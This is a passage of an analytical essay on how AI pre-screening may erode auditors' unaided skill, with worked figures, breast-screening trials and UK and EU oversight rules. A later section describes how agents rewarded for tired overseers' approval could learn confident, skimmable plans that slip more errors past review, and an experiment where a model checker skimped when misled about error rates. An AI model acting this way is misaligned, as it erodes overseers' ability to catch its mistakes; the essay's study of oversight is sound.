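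In a long outage, the number of staff could matter even more than their skill. The figures in the table assume reviewers have time to read all 100,000 transactions, but a firm that has cut its team to the size needed for 2,930 flagged items doesn't have enough people to do that. If an ordinary transaction takes a third as long to review as a flagged one, the remaining reviewers could read 8,790 in a year, with about 88 faults among them. They would find 70 of those with a skill of 80% and 53 with a skill of 60%, and over 900 faults would get through either way. The firm could easily blame the whole failure on a shortage of people and never discover that its reviewers' skill had also declined.

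### Why a weaker checker makes the tool look better

A firm might try to measure the tool's catch rate by having reviewers re-check the items it cleared. In the example, the tool cleared 97,070 transactions, 50 of them faulty. No firm would re-check them all, but using the full count keeps the arithmetic simple. If u is the reviewers' unaided skill, they find 50u of the faults. Assuming they also confirm all 950 faulty items the tool flagged, the firm now knows of 950 + 50u faults, and the tool's apparent catch rate is 950 / (950 + 50u).

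The true rate is 95%. The apparent rate is 950 / 990, or 96.0%, when u is 0.8, and rises to 950 / 980, or 96.9%, when u is 0.6. The tool hasn't changed, but it looks better because the reviewers have overlooked more of its mistakes. The table repeats the calculation for a tool that has deteriorated and now catches only half of the faults.

| Reviewers' unaided skill | Misses found, 95% tool | Apparent catch rate, 95% tool | Misses found, 50% tool | Apparent catch rate, 50% tool |
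|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 95.0% | 500 | 50.0% |
| 80% | 40 | 96.0% | 400 | 55.6% |
| 60% | 30 | 96.9% | 300 | 62.5% |
| 20% | 10 | 99.0% | 100 | 83.3% |
| No re-check | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If the firm re-checks nothing, it knows only about the faults the tool flagged, so even the deteriorated tool seems to miss nothing. Weak reviewers would still expose a collapse if they re-checked everything. They would underestimate how bad the tool had become, but the number of misses they found would jump from 30 to 300, which would lead managers to ask why.

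Slow changes are harder to detect. Suppose that, across batches of 1,000 faults, the tool's true catch rate slips from 95% to 93.5% while the reviewers' skill falls from 80% to 60%. At first the tool misses 50 faults and the reviewers find 40 of them. Later it misses 65 and they find 39. The apparent catch rate, which is the tool's share of all faults found, is 96.0% both times, so the tool looks stable in the firm's records. But the number of faults that neither the tool nor the reviewers find has risen from 10 to 26.

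A single figure for skill may also overstate how well reviewers find the tool's misses because, as noted earlier, they get little practice with the kinds of fault it tends to clear. They could catch 80% of faults on average but only 20% of those the tool misses. A tool that catches 95% of faults would then appear to catch 99%. The prevalence effect would lower their detection rate for these misses further, because only about one cleared item in 1,940 is faulty.

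A firm could correct for this if it knew what share of the tool's misses its reviewers catch. If they catch 60% and have found 30, the tool missed 50. But the firm has to measure that share separately, for instance by planting errors for the reviewers to find. Otherwise it is relying on its reviewers to judge the tool, then taking the tool's good record as a reason not to worry about the reviewers.

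### What the usual performance figures miss

Managers often have other figures, such as the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the tool's verdict. Suppose Team A and Team B each dismiss the flag on 1,900 of the 2,930 flagged items. Team A's dismissals include 19 faulty transactions, and Team B's include 100. Both teams have an override rate of 65%, but Team B has let through about five times as many of the faults that the tool found.

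A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If reviewers start to reject fewer flags, the tool may be raising fewer false alarms, or reviewers may trust it more or no longer recognise a false alarm. A high rate doesn't prove skill either. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters with the better tool would have done better if they had never overruled it. The override rate also excludes the items the tool clears, because reviewers never see them.

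A team can complete more cases in a given time even as its checking gets worse. AccComp bought its program to free its accountants for other work, and it did, but some of the time they saved came from no longer reading the reports they filed. On a chart of cases per day, an accountant who has stopped checking looks the same as one who has become more efficient.

AccComp wouldn't have learned much about the loss of skill by asking its staff. One accountant later recalled having "no worries whatsoever" during the years with the program, and another said there had been no danger because it worked. People can report only the gaps they know about, and these accountants did not know that the allocation step existed. They described their skills much more accurately once the program was gone, but by then clients were already complaining.

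According to the 2018 paper, the accountants trusted the program partly because neither the tax office nor auditors complained about its reports. The reports were sound, but the lack of complaints showed only that the program worked, not that the accountants had kept their skills. An audit firm's clients and regulators likewise see the finished audit, whose quality depends on both the auditors and their tools.

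Because skill is hard to measure, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that managers check whether staff follow what the software is doing, keep up their knowledge of the subject and examine the output. These checks might have helped managers notice the problem at AccComp, where staff had stopped doing all three. They would be less useful with pre-screening, because a reviewer who studies every flagged item with care could honestly say she does all three and still not have seen an ordinary ledger entry for years.

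### What the largest UK audit firms monitor

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) covers how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and maintain their automated tools. It reports that none of them formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. They mostly tracked the more widely used tools, and mainly counted how many audit teams used each one, typically for licensing. One firm compared usage with a target.

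All six firms had processes to test whether a tool worked as intended before they released it, for example by comparing its output with the expected result. But most of them typically repeated the approval only when someone changed the tool. One firm also required a new approval at least every three years. A tool can get worse without any change to its software if the cases change, as happened with Google's mammography AI. A firm that waits for a software update before testing again could miss that kind of decline.

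The finding is also somewhat dated, because the firms answered in the second quarter of 2024. They were already planning to improve their monitoring, and the FRC notes that firms may sometimes discover problems with a tool when they investigate the causes of a poor audit. But better monitoring of audit quality wouldn't necessarily reveal deskilling. In the example, a firm that measured its results perfectly would get a joint catch rate of 93.1% and still not know whether its reviewers' unaided skill was 80% or 60%.

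In March 2026 the regulator asked for more when it published guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps by itself. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. According to a summary by the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), audit firms should keep monitoring AI tools for unexpected behaviour and for any effect on audit quality, and the people who review the output must be competent to spot its deficiencies. But the guidance doesn't deal with the erosion of expertise over time.

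The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026*, published in July 2026, reports that AI techniques such as transaction scoring are increasingly common in the audits the FRC inspects, but that it saw only limited use of generative AI. The regulator says firms' monitoring must develop along with the technology, but the report's technology section doesn't say whether the six firms have started to measure the effect on audit quality. The FRC also announces a review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI. That review seems to leave out transaction scoring by other kinds of model, although scoring is the technique closest to pre-screening and the one auditors already use most.

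Inspection results don't measure how well auditors work without their tools. The FRC inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle and judged that 79% needed no more than limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Three needed significant improvements, down from ten. These results are good news about audit quality and don't suggest that auditors are losing skill. But inspectors assess the audit that a team produced with its tools available, so the results could stay the same for some time even if the team's unaided skill were falling.

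### Whether lost skill has caused a known failure

None of the studies described so far traces a real audit failure to reviewers who had lost skill by relying on AI pre-screening. AccComp comes closest, but its program was not AI and did not sort cases. The UK regulator, the FRC, has issued guidance on AI in auditing. Barbour (2026), a policy director at ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, notes in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that the guidance is not a response to deficiencies the FRC had found in audits.

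The lack of a missed fault traced to skill loss is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because such a link would be hard to establish. Someone would first have to discover the missed fault. An investigator would then have to show that the reviewer could once have found it unaided and no longer could, which requires test scores that few employers have. The investigator would also have to rule out complacency, automation bias and the rarity of faults, which can all cause the same miss.

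Audit firms investigate the causes of poor audits. The FRC lists common ones, including too much reliance on the previous year's work, too little attention to areas that seem routine, and senior reviewers who become involved too late. Skill lost through reliance on tools is not on the list. But these investigations usually start from a deficiency that somebody has found, so a miss that nobody discovers never triggers one. An investigator who concludes that an auditor didn't challenge a figure may also have no reason to ask whether she still had the skill to do so.

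Air accident investigators have much better records, since flight recorders preserve what the crew said and did. Even so, the best-known crash in debates about automation and skill has no simple explanation. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose too far, the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recovered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write that the aviation field has identified skill erosion as a key reason for such accidents, citing a study of this crash by Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik.

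The official investigation supports a narrower claim. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, cited the pilots' lack of any training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed readings there. That is closer to never learning a skill than to losing one, and the BEA did not list loss of skill among the causes. It also named other factors, including the crew's surprise, weak coordination between the pilots and the lack of a clear display of the airspeed fault.

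The BEA's findings do resemble the AccComp case in one respect. Earlier crews had lost their airspeed readings and repeatedly failed to apply the correct procedure, but the industry's reporting systems had not detected the pattern. Those flights had landed safely, much as AccComp's reports had gone through without complaint, so the weakness remained until a crew met the same fault and could not cope with it.

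Auditors have far more time to respond than the pilots had, but the pilots knew that the autopilot had disconnected. When a pre-screening tool starts clearing more faulty transactions, its reviewers may get no warning that they need to use their skills.

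## Whether human oversight still works when the overseer has lost the skill

Rules that require human oversight of AI tools assume that a person can catch what the tool gets wrong. Pre-screening gives several reasons to doubt this, and together they form an argument:

1. An overseer must be able to recognise a wrong result without the tool's help.
2. People keep this ability only if they practise it.
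3. Pre-screening takes away much of the practice.
4. Nobody notices the loss while the tool is working.
5. The human check therefore fails just when the firm needs it.

The studies of skill decay, accountants and pilots make it plausible that reviewers lose skill through lack of practice, although nobody has measured this in people who see only flagged items. The AccComp case shows that such a loss can stay hidden for years. Even if auditors are just as vulnerable, whether oversight still works depends on what the overseer has to do and whether a weaker check amounts to a failed one.

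Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe how an organisation can keep human oversight in name while losing the capacity to scrutinise what the machine recommends, which is the outcome the argument predicts. The paper is a perspective article with no new data, so it does not show how often this happens.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, the overseer takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. In error detection, the overseer identifies a bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the overseer overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that the two do better together than either would alone.

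Taking over from the AI during an outage depends heavily on unaided skill. Detecting errors may take less, because checking a suspicion is often easier than forming one. An auditor who would never have picked out a false invoice can still confirm that it is false by phoning the supplier. An overseer can therefore handle flagged items with less unaided skill than the argument assumes. But errors the AI fails to flag raise no suspicion, so the overseer still needs the skill to find them.

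Someone other than the reviewer can notice a problem. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies results over a longer period and can have the system retrained. They add a compliance layer that enforces regulations and contracts. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report while a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the software's results. Oversight therefore needs at least one person who can tell a right result from a wrong one without relying on the tool, but not every reviewer has to be able to do so.

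The overseer also has to see the relevant cases and have the authority to act. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A reviewer who is responsible for transactions the AI clears without sending them to her is in this position even before she loses any skill.

The argument's conclusion is also too strong. A team whose unaided catch rate has dropped from 80% to 60% still finds most of the faults. The danger of that drop depends on how often the firm needs the team to work unaided, how much harm a missed fault would do, and whether anything else would catch it.

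### Whether the skill is obsolete

The most direct objection is that nobody needs the skill any more, and breast screening gives this some support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI software working alone found 98 cancers for every 100 that two radiologists found (95% confidence interval 93 to 104). If software can match two radiologists in routine use, patients may lose little when radiologists get worse at reading mammograms.

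But the software may find a similar number of cancers but not the same ones, and the trial's result holds only for similar images. When the data shift, as they did for Google's mammography AI, someone must be able to recognise that the software's results have changed.

In breast screening, a woman whose cancer the software missed may return with symptoms, and a laboratory can confirm the diagnosis. Hospitals can therefore count many of the software's misses, even if their radiologists could not have found them on the image. Auditors learn much less about what their software misses, because a false entry that gets past both the software and the auditor may never be discovered. Even if the tools in both fields were equally accurate, the same searching skill could be close to obsolete in breast screening and still necessary in auditing.

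Whether oversight still works after auditors lose a skill depends on the kind of fault they need to find. A simple rule can find every invoice that a company has paid twice under the same number, so an audit firm loses nothing if its auditors forget how to spot those duplicates by eye. But the pre-screening tool may miss entries that the company always posts to the wrong account, and the firm still needs people who can find them unless it has another check that does.

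### A second system in place of the reviewer

A firm could also accept the loss of skill and buy a second tool to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether the two tools make the same mistakes. Their errors are independent if the second tool is no more likely to miss a fault the first missed than one the first caught. The share of faults that both tools miss is the first tool's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the second also misses.

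The table applies this to 1,000 faults, of which the first tool misses 50 (5%). It assumes that the second checker examines every case, including those the first tool cleared.

| Second checker | Share of the tool's misses it also misses | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 |
| Person who misses 20% of all faults, independent errors | 20% | 10 |
| Person who misses 40% of all faults, independent errors | 40% | 20 |
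| Person who misses 20% of all faults but 60% of the tool's misses | 60% | 30 |
| Second tool that misses 5% of all faults, independent errors | 5% | 2.5 |
| Second tool that misses 5% of all faults but 60% of the first tool's misses | 60% | 30 |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tool's, a skilled reviewer reduces the uncaught faults from 5% to 1%. If she tends to overlook the same faults as the tool, 3% remain, even though her overall catch rate is the same. In this example, shared blind spots leave more faults uncaught than a fall in her catch rate from 80% to 60%, which leaves 2%. A second tool with the same blind spots does no better than she does, however high its overall catch rate.

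Radiologists and AI software seem to miss some of the same cancers in breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one product gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Some of the interval cancers were probably not visible at screening, so no checker could have found them. But an earlier version of the software had given its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers, so the update improved detection only of cancers that radiologists were already finding.

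If an audit firm tests a second tool on faults its auditors have found in the past, the tool could score well but add little to what the firm already catches, and the firm might not notice.

The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests that one language model could review another's work, since models may differ in their abilities and biases. The FRC adds that even the same model can usefully review its own output if given different instructions. Either arrangement may help, but a firm can't assume that the errors in the original work and the review are independent. It has to find out what share of the original mistakes the review catches.

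Someone also has to judge the items the second tool flags. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first, its errors are independent of the first tool's, and the firm runs it on the 97,070 transactions the first tool cleared. It would flag about 47 of the 50 faulty transactions and 1,940 sound ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged items would be faulty. To sort them, reviewers would need a good sense of how sound entries vary, an ability that pre-screening puts at risk.

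Adding AI to a team of reviewers who still do the whole job may produce better results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, ScreenTrustCAD also tested AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than the conventional arrangement. The radiologists stayed in practice because they still read every examination, but this design doesn't help a firm that wants to save reviewing time.

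Statistical monitoring is a cheaper substitute. If the catch rate of the tool in the worked example fell from 95% to 50%, the number of flagged items would drop from 2,930 to 2,480, and an analyst who knew nothing about ledgers could see that something had changed. If the rate fell only to 93.5%, the tool would flag 2,915 items, and nobody would be suspicious of a difference of 15. Even the larger drop may only mean that the company made fewer mistakes, and someone has to read the entries to find out.

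### The MASAI trial

Another objection is that even if reviewers lose skill, a reviewer working with the tool still catches more than the reviewer ever did alone. The best evidence for this is the Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every examination.

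AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software scored each examination in the AI-supported group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. Lund University notes that the software also marked suspicious findings on the images.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
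|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The catch rate rose but the false alarm rate did not, and radiologists did 44% less reading. The higher catch rate is unlikely to be due to chance. Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports a p-value of 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about three times in a hundred if the two methods were equally good.

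The result is weaker for interval cancers, which matter most here because they include the cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 interval cancers instead of 93 in groups of about 53,000 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes this reduction as not significant. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading by more than a set margin, and it did.

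MASAI is strong evidence that a ranking and marking tool can improve the joint catch rate while saving a great deal of work. Anyone who argues against such tools because of lost skill has to start by accepting this gain. But at least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what happens when a tool removes cases from human review. The catch rate of 80.5% is also a combined result for radiologists and software. It doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done without the software at the end of the trial, or how well radiologists who have trained with it from the start will do.

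### AI and audit quality

The evidence from auditing is less direct. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, used more than 407,000 CVs to identify when each of 648 American audit offices first hired someone with AI skills between 2011 and 2019. They compared offices before and after that hire with offices that had not made one.

Offices with AI staff made fewer errors in their going-concern opinions, the warnings auditors issue when a company may not survive the next year. The error rate fell by about a third from an average of 1.8%, although the estimate was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer warnings about companies that did not go bankrupt. AI made no measurable difference to how often auditors failed to warn about companies that did, which is the more important error for anyone worried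 about problems going unnoticed.

The findings on restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are also mixed. Law and Shen found no significant fall in restatements overall, but the most serious kind fell by about 35%, again significant at the 10% level. They estimated that restatements involving the American financial regulator fell by 125% of the average rate. A fall of more than 100% is impossible, so the estimate must be very imprecise.

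A study by Fedyk and colleagues linked AI to slower growth in auditor jobs and concluded that AI "ultimately displaces human auditors". Law and Shen object that slower growth is not a fall, and question how robust the statistical result is. In their own data, offices that hired AI staff later had 4.3% more auditor jobs than other offices, mainly at junior and middle levels. None of the 11 audit partners they interviewed thought AI had replaced auditors or would do so.

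Staffing matters because a firm with plenty of auditors can search a ledger by hand when its tool fails, but having more juniors doesn't mean they are learning to search. The study measures audit results and job numbers, neither of which shows how auditors perform without their tools. It also uses the hiring of AI specialists as a rough sign of AI use, and its data end before generative AI reached audit firms. Still, the study suggests that AI tools have slightly improved some aspects of audit quality, so critics can't assume that the combined system of auditors and tools is worse.

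### How often the tool would have to fail

Suppose reviewers found 80% of faults before the firm bought the tool. Reviewers and the tool together catch 93%, but reviewers working alone now catch only 60%. If the tool is down for a share q of the time, and everybody knows when it is, the average catch rate is 93% × (1 − q) + 60% × q. This equals the old 80% when q is 13 ÷ 33, or about 39%. The tool would have to be down for more than about 144 days a year before the firm caught fewer faults on average than it did before buying the tool.

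The table shows the break-even point for other values, including a less helpful tool that raises the joint catch rate only to 85%.

| Reviewers' unaided skill after the loss | Break-even with a joint catch rate of 93% | Break-even with a joint catch rate of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 57% of the time | 33% of the time |
| 60% | 39% | 20% |
| 40% | 25% | 11% |
| 20% | 18% | 8% |
| 0% | 14% | 6% |

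Even if the reviewers forgot everything, the better tool would have to be down for 51 days a year, or 14% of the time, to reach the break-even point. Cutting staff as well hardly changes the result. For the reduced team from the earlier example, which had time to find only 53 of the 1,000 faults in a year-long outage, the break-even point is 15%. Many firms never caught 80% of all faults, because they read only a sample of the ledger, so for them the comparison favors the tool even more.

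Outages that everybody notices are therefore a poor reason to worry about lost skill, at least on average. The case for concern has to rest on failures that go unnoticed, are concentrated in one kind of fault or at one moment, or do far more harm than an ordinary miss.

Suppose first that the tool deteriorates unnoticed until it catches only half of the faults. The reviewers confirm 98% of the faulty items they receive, so the firm catches 490 faults a year and misses 510. It misses 69 when the tool works properly, and it missed 200 before it had the tool. The reviewers' unaided skill does not affect these figures, because they never see the items the tool clears. Their skill matters only if it affects how soon someone notices the failure.

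| Over three years | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| No tool, reviewers find 80% | 600 |
| Tool fails for two months before someone notices | 281 |
| Tool fails for two years before someone notices | 1,089 |

The firm is far better off with the tool if the failure lasts two months, but far worse off if it lasts two years. How long it lasts depends on more than the reviewers' skill. Excellent reviewers who never look at cleared items could take just as long to notice the failure as poor ones.

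Even when the tool works as designed, it can leave the firm worse off if the faults it misses are concentrated in one kind. Suppose all 50 faults it misses are of the same kind. Reviewers who read everything would have missed 10 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950, or 200 in total. With the tool, the firm misses all 50 and, at a confirmation rate of 98%, 19 of the others, or 69 in total. If every fault costs the same, the firm is clearly better off with the tool. But if each fault of the special kind costs more than about 4.3 times as much as an ordinary one, the firm was better off without it. Costs can differ because 50 false sales entries a manager made deliberately may turn a loss into a profit, while 50 scattered typing errors may cancel each other out.

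If a whole firm uses the same tool, that tool may miss the same kind of entry at every client. Individual auditors tend to overlook different things, so one auditor's weakness affects only the companies she audits.

These losses follow from the decision to let cleared items through unseen, and they can occur even if no one has lost any skill. Lost skill matters when the firm tries to fix this by having people re-check the cleared items, because weak reviewers make the tool look better than it is.

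### What Article 14 and the FRC's guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs. An audit firm would first have to establish whether its tool counts as high-risk.

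The requirement is not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Article 14 lists what an overseer should be able to do, but it doesn't include a test of how well she finds faults with the system switched off. A company could reasonably believe it had complied if it trained its staff to understand the system, warned them about automation bias, and gave them a button to override it. One could also argue that the test is implied, because nobody can watch for anomalies effectively without being able to find faults unaided. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them.

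The FRC's March 2026 guidance comes closer to addressing skill. It says reviewers of an AI tool's output need "the appropriate competence to identify potential deficiencies", which may include specialist expertise. It also says reviewers may need to form an independent view, for example by reading the source document behind a summary or drawing up their own list of risks to compare with the tool's.

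The guidance describes in some detail how a firm might test the tool with ordinary cases, unusual cases and cases that target its known weaknesses. Its sections on certification, staff education and human review don't describe a similar test for reviewers. Yet one of the reasons the FRC lists for controlling a tool's use more tightly is that reviewers may not reliably identify the tool's deficiencies. A firm can't know whether its own reviewers have this problem unless it tests them, but the guidance leaves that testing to the firm's judgement.

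Two other passages in the FRC's guidance could make the problem worse, although each is reasonable alone. The FRC says that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently performs well in testing and staff know how to use it. It also accepts a higher risk of deficient output from a tool if the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is still lower than with the alternatives. The second passage uses the same reasoning as the break-even calculation, which is sound as long as the assumptions about the tool and the reviewers hold. But less review means less practice, so a firm that sensibly follows the guidance for years may weaken the human check it would need if the tool got worse.

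In *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), an interviewee named Clark makes a related criticism. He was disappointed that the guidance covered automation bias in a single paragraph, given its possible long-term effect on professional judgement. This is slightly unfair, since the guidance mentions automation bias in several places, though never in much depth.

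The FRC said when it published the guidance that the human auditor is always accountable, so its position on responsibility hasn't changed. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* also mentions a draft statement on the ethical use of AI, which a group of accountancy bodies put out for consultation in June 2026. Accountability gives firms a reason to keep their auditors competent, but it can't restore a skill that an auditor has lost. If nobody tests for the loss, she may accept responsibility in good faith for work she can no longer check.

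### AI agents and AI-written code

An AI coding agent may plan a change to a program, edit the files, run tests and then ask a developer to approve the result. Mitchell and colleagues argue that when developers supervise agents this way, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper draws on other people's research and proposes remedies without testing them.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the person who uses an agent usually has to oversee it as well. She wants the task finished, but she also has to judge whether each step is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, reasoning and file changes faster than she can read them and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful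 account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Much of this is inattention and over-trust, which can affect a developer who has lost no skill. Workload alone could have the same effect. A developer with six hours a day for review can spend 30 minutes on each of 12 changes, but only six minutes on each if agents produce 60. She might find nearly every fault in a test that gave her enough time and still miss many at work. More training wouldn't help her much, because what she lacks is time.

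The argument about lost skill applies to code in a slightly different form. A coding agent diagnoses the problem, writes the solution and explains it, rather than only flagging items. A developer who only approves its changes therefore loses practice in writing code and working out why it fails. Shen and Tamkin's experiment with software engineers suggests that this practice matters.

On the other hand, a second check is easier to arrange for code than for a ledger. A developer can run a program and see whether it does what it should, without being skilled at spotting errors by eye. The objection that another system can replace the reviewer is therefore stronger for code than for auditing, provided the test and the code don't share a mistake. If an agent misinterprets the task and writes both, the code may pass a test that checks for the wrong thing.

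Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of their actions. If tired overseers approve plans because the plans read well, training may reward agents for plans that are easy to skim.

For example, one agent might set out its doubts and the details of each plan, while another writes short, confident summaries.

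| | Detailed agent | Confident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans, out of 100 | 10 | 12 |
| Share of good plans that overseers approve | 95% | 98% |
| Share of wrong plans that overseers approve | 30% | 80% |
| Approvals, out of 100 | 88.5 | 95.8 |
| Wrong plans approved, out of 100 | 3 | 9.6 |

A developer who trained for overseers' approval would choose the confident agent, even though it makes more mistakes and gets three times as many past them. The next overseers would then see even less that might prompt a question.

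An audit firm could create a similar loop by retraining its pre-screening tool on its reviewers' verdicts. Reviewers who recognise 98% of the 950 faulty items they receive would wrongly label 19 as sound. Reviewers who recognise 90% would mislabel 95, and the next version of the tool might learn to clear items like those. No one would label the 50 faulty items that the tool had already cleared.

Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. They agree that better explanations and records would help, but note that people rarely read explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong. AccComp's accountants are an example of people not reading explanations closely.

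They are less convincing on the objection that better-trained agents will need less oversight. Part of their reply is that developers are moving from human feedback towards feedback from other AI systems, which makes people a less reliable source of correction. That may be true, but it also weakens their argument about a feedback loop, because approvals by tired people affect training less if fewer of them are used.

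They call the loop potential and cite no measurement of it in a deployed system. To look for it, a developer would need to compare overseers' approvals with a separate measure of whether they had checked the work properly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such a comparison before relying on approvals for training.

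## Checks that reveal lost skill and missed errors

An audit firm that relies on a pre-screening tool needs to know how many errors the tool misses and how well its reviewers could find them unaided. It can measure the tool by re-checking some of the items the tool cleared, and measure its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases or testing them with the tool off. Re-checks alone aren't enough, because the person doing them can miss errors too if they lack the skill to find them.

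### Blind re-checks of cleared items

In a blind re-check, a person examines an item without knowing what the tool decided. The firm mixes a random sample of cleared items with some flagged ones and removes the tool's scores and verdicts from all of them. If the sample held only cleared items, the reviewer would know the tool had cleared them and might read less carefully.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested a version of this problem on a language model that checked nine figures in each AI-drafted brief against company filings. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the model checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when told the true error rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would react, but telling them how good the tool is seems an unnecessary risk.

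When the reviewer and the tool disagree, someone else has to recheck the evidence, because the reviewer may be wrong. In a study described in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies.

If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of cleared items, the tool may still have missed some. Suppose a share p of the cleared items is faulty, and the reviewer recognises a faulty item with probability u, her unaided skill. She then finds a fault in any given item with probability pu, so the chance that she finds none in n items is (1 − pu)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. This bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, for a perfect checker, and about 3/(nu) for a checker with skill u.

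The table applies this to the hypothetical audit, in which the tool flags 950 faulty transactions and clears 97,070 items.

| Checker's unaided skill | Clean items needed to rule out a fault rate above 0.1% | Upper bound after 3,000 clean items | Lowest catch rate for the tool that fits this bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.100% | 91% |
| 80% | 3,750 | 0.125% | 89% |
| 60% | 5,000 | 0.167% | 85% |
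| 20% | 15,000 | 0.500% | 66% |

After 3,000 clean items, a firm that takes its reviewers to be perfect would conclude that the tool catches at least 91% of faults. If they actually find 60%, the evidence supports only 85%. If they find just 20% of the kind of fault the tool tends to miss, it supports only 66%. The firm therefore has to measure its reviewers' skill before it can measure the tool's catch rate. (The apparent catch rate described earlier has the same weakness.)

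Even with a good tool, a sample of cleared items will often contain a faulty one. At a catch rate of 95%, 3,000 cleared items contain about 1.5 faulty ones on average, and a perfect checker would find at least one in nearly four out of five such samples, so the firm shouldn't conclude from one find that the tool has broken. One find does raise the upper bound on the rate of faulty items to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of items checked, so the firm would need to check about 4,740 items to rule out a rate above 0.1%.

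Much smaller samples can reveal a large drop in the tool's catch rate. If the rate fell to 50%, one in 195 cleared items would be faulty. A perfect checker would then need to read 585 cleared items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. A checker who catches 80% of faults would need to read about 730, and one who catches 60% would need to read about 975.

Some firms may want to use re-checks to decide when people can stop checking an AI tool's work altogether. Lijo works through an example in which checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of an AI's drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors. The result applies only to that kind of task.

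A random sample is a poor way to find a rare but harmful kind of fault. If all the tool's misses are false sales entries, a random sample of 3,000 cleared items will contain only one or two of them. The firm can sample extra items where a miss would do the most harm, such as large sales just before the year end, but it must report those results separately because they are weak evidence about the rest of the ledger.

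### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known fault that a firm places among real cases to test whether reviewers find it. The test measures different things depending on where the firm places the error.

| Where the firm plants the error | What the catch rate measures |
|---|---|
| In the raw ledger, before the tool sorts it | The tool and the reviewers together |
| Among the flagged items | Judgement on flagged items |
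| In a case shown to the reviewer with the tool's verdict "sound" | Ability to resist wrong advice |
| In an unsorted pile, with the tool off | Unaided skill, although rare seeds also bring in the prevalence effect |

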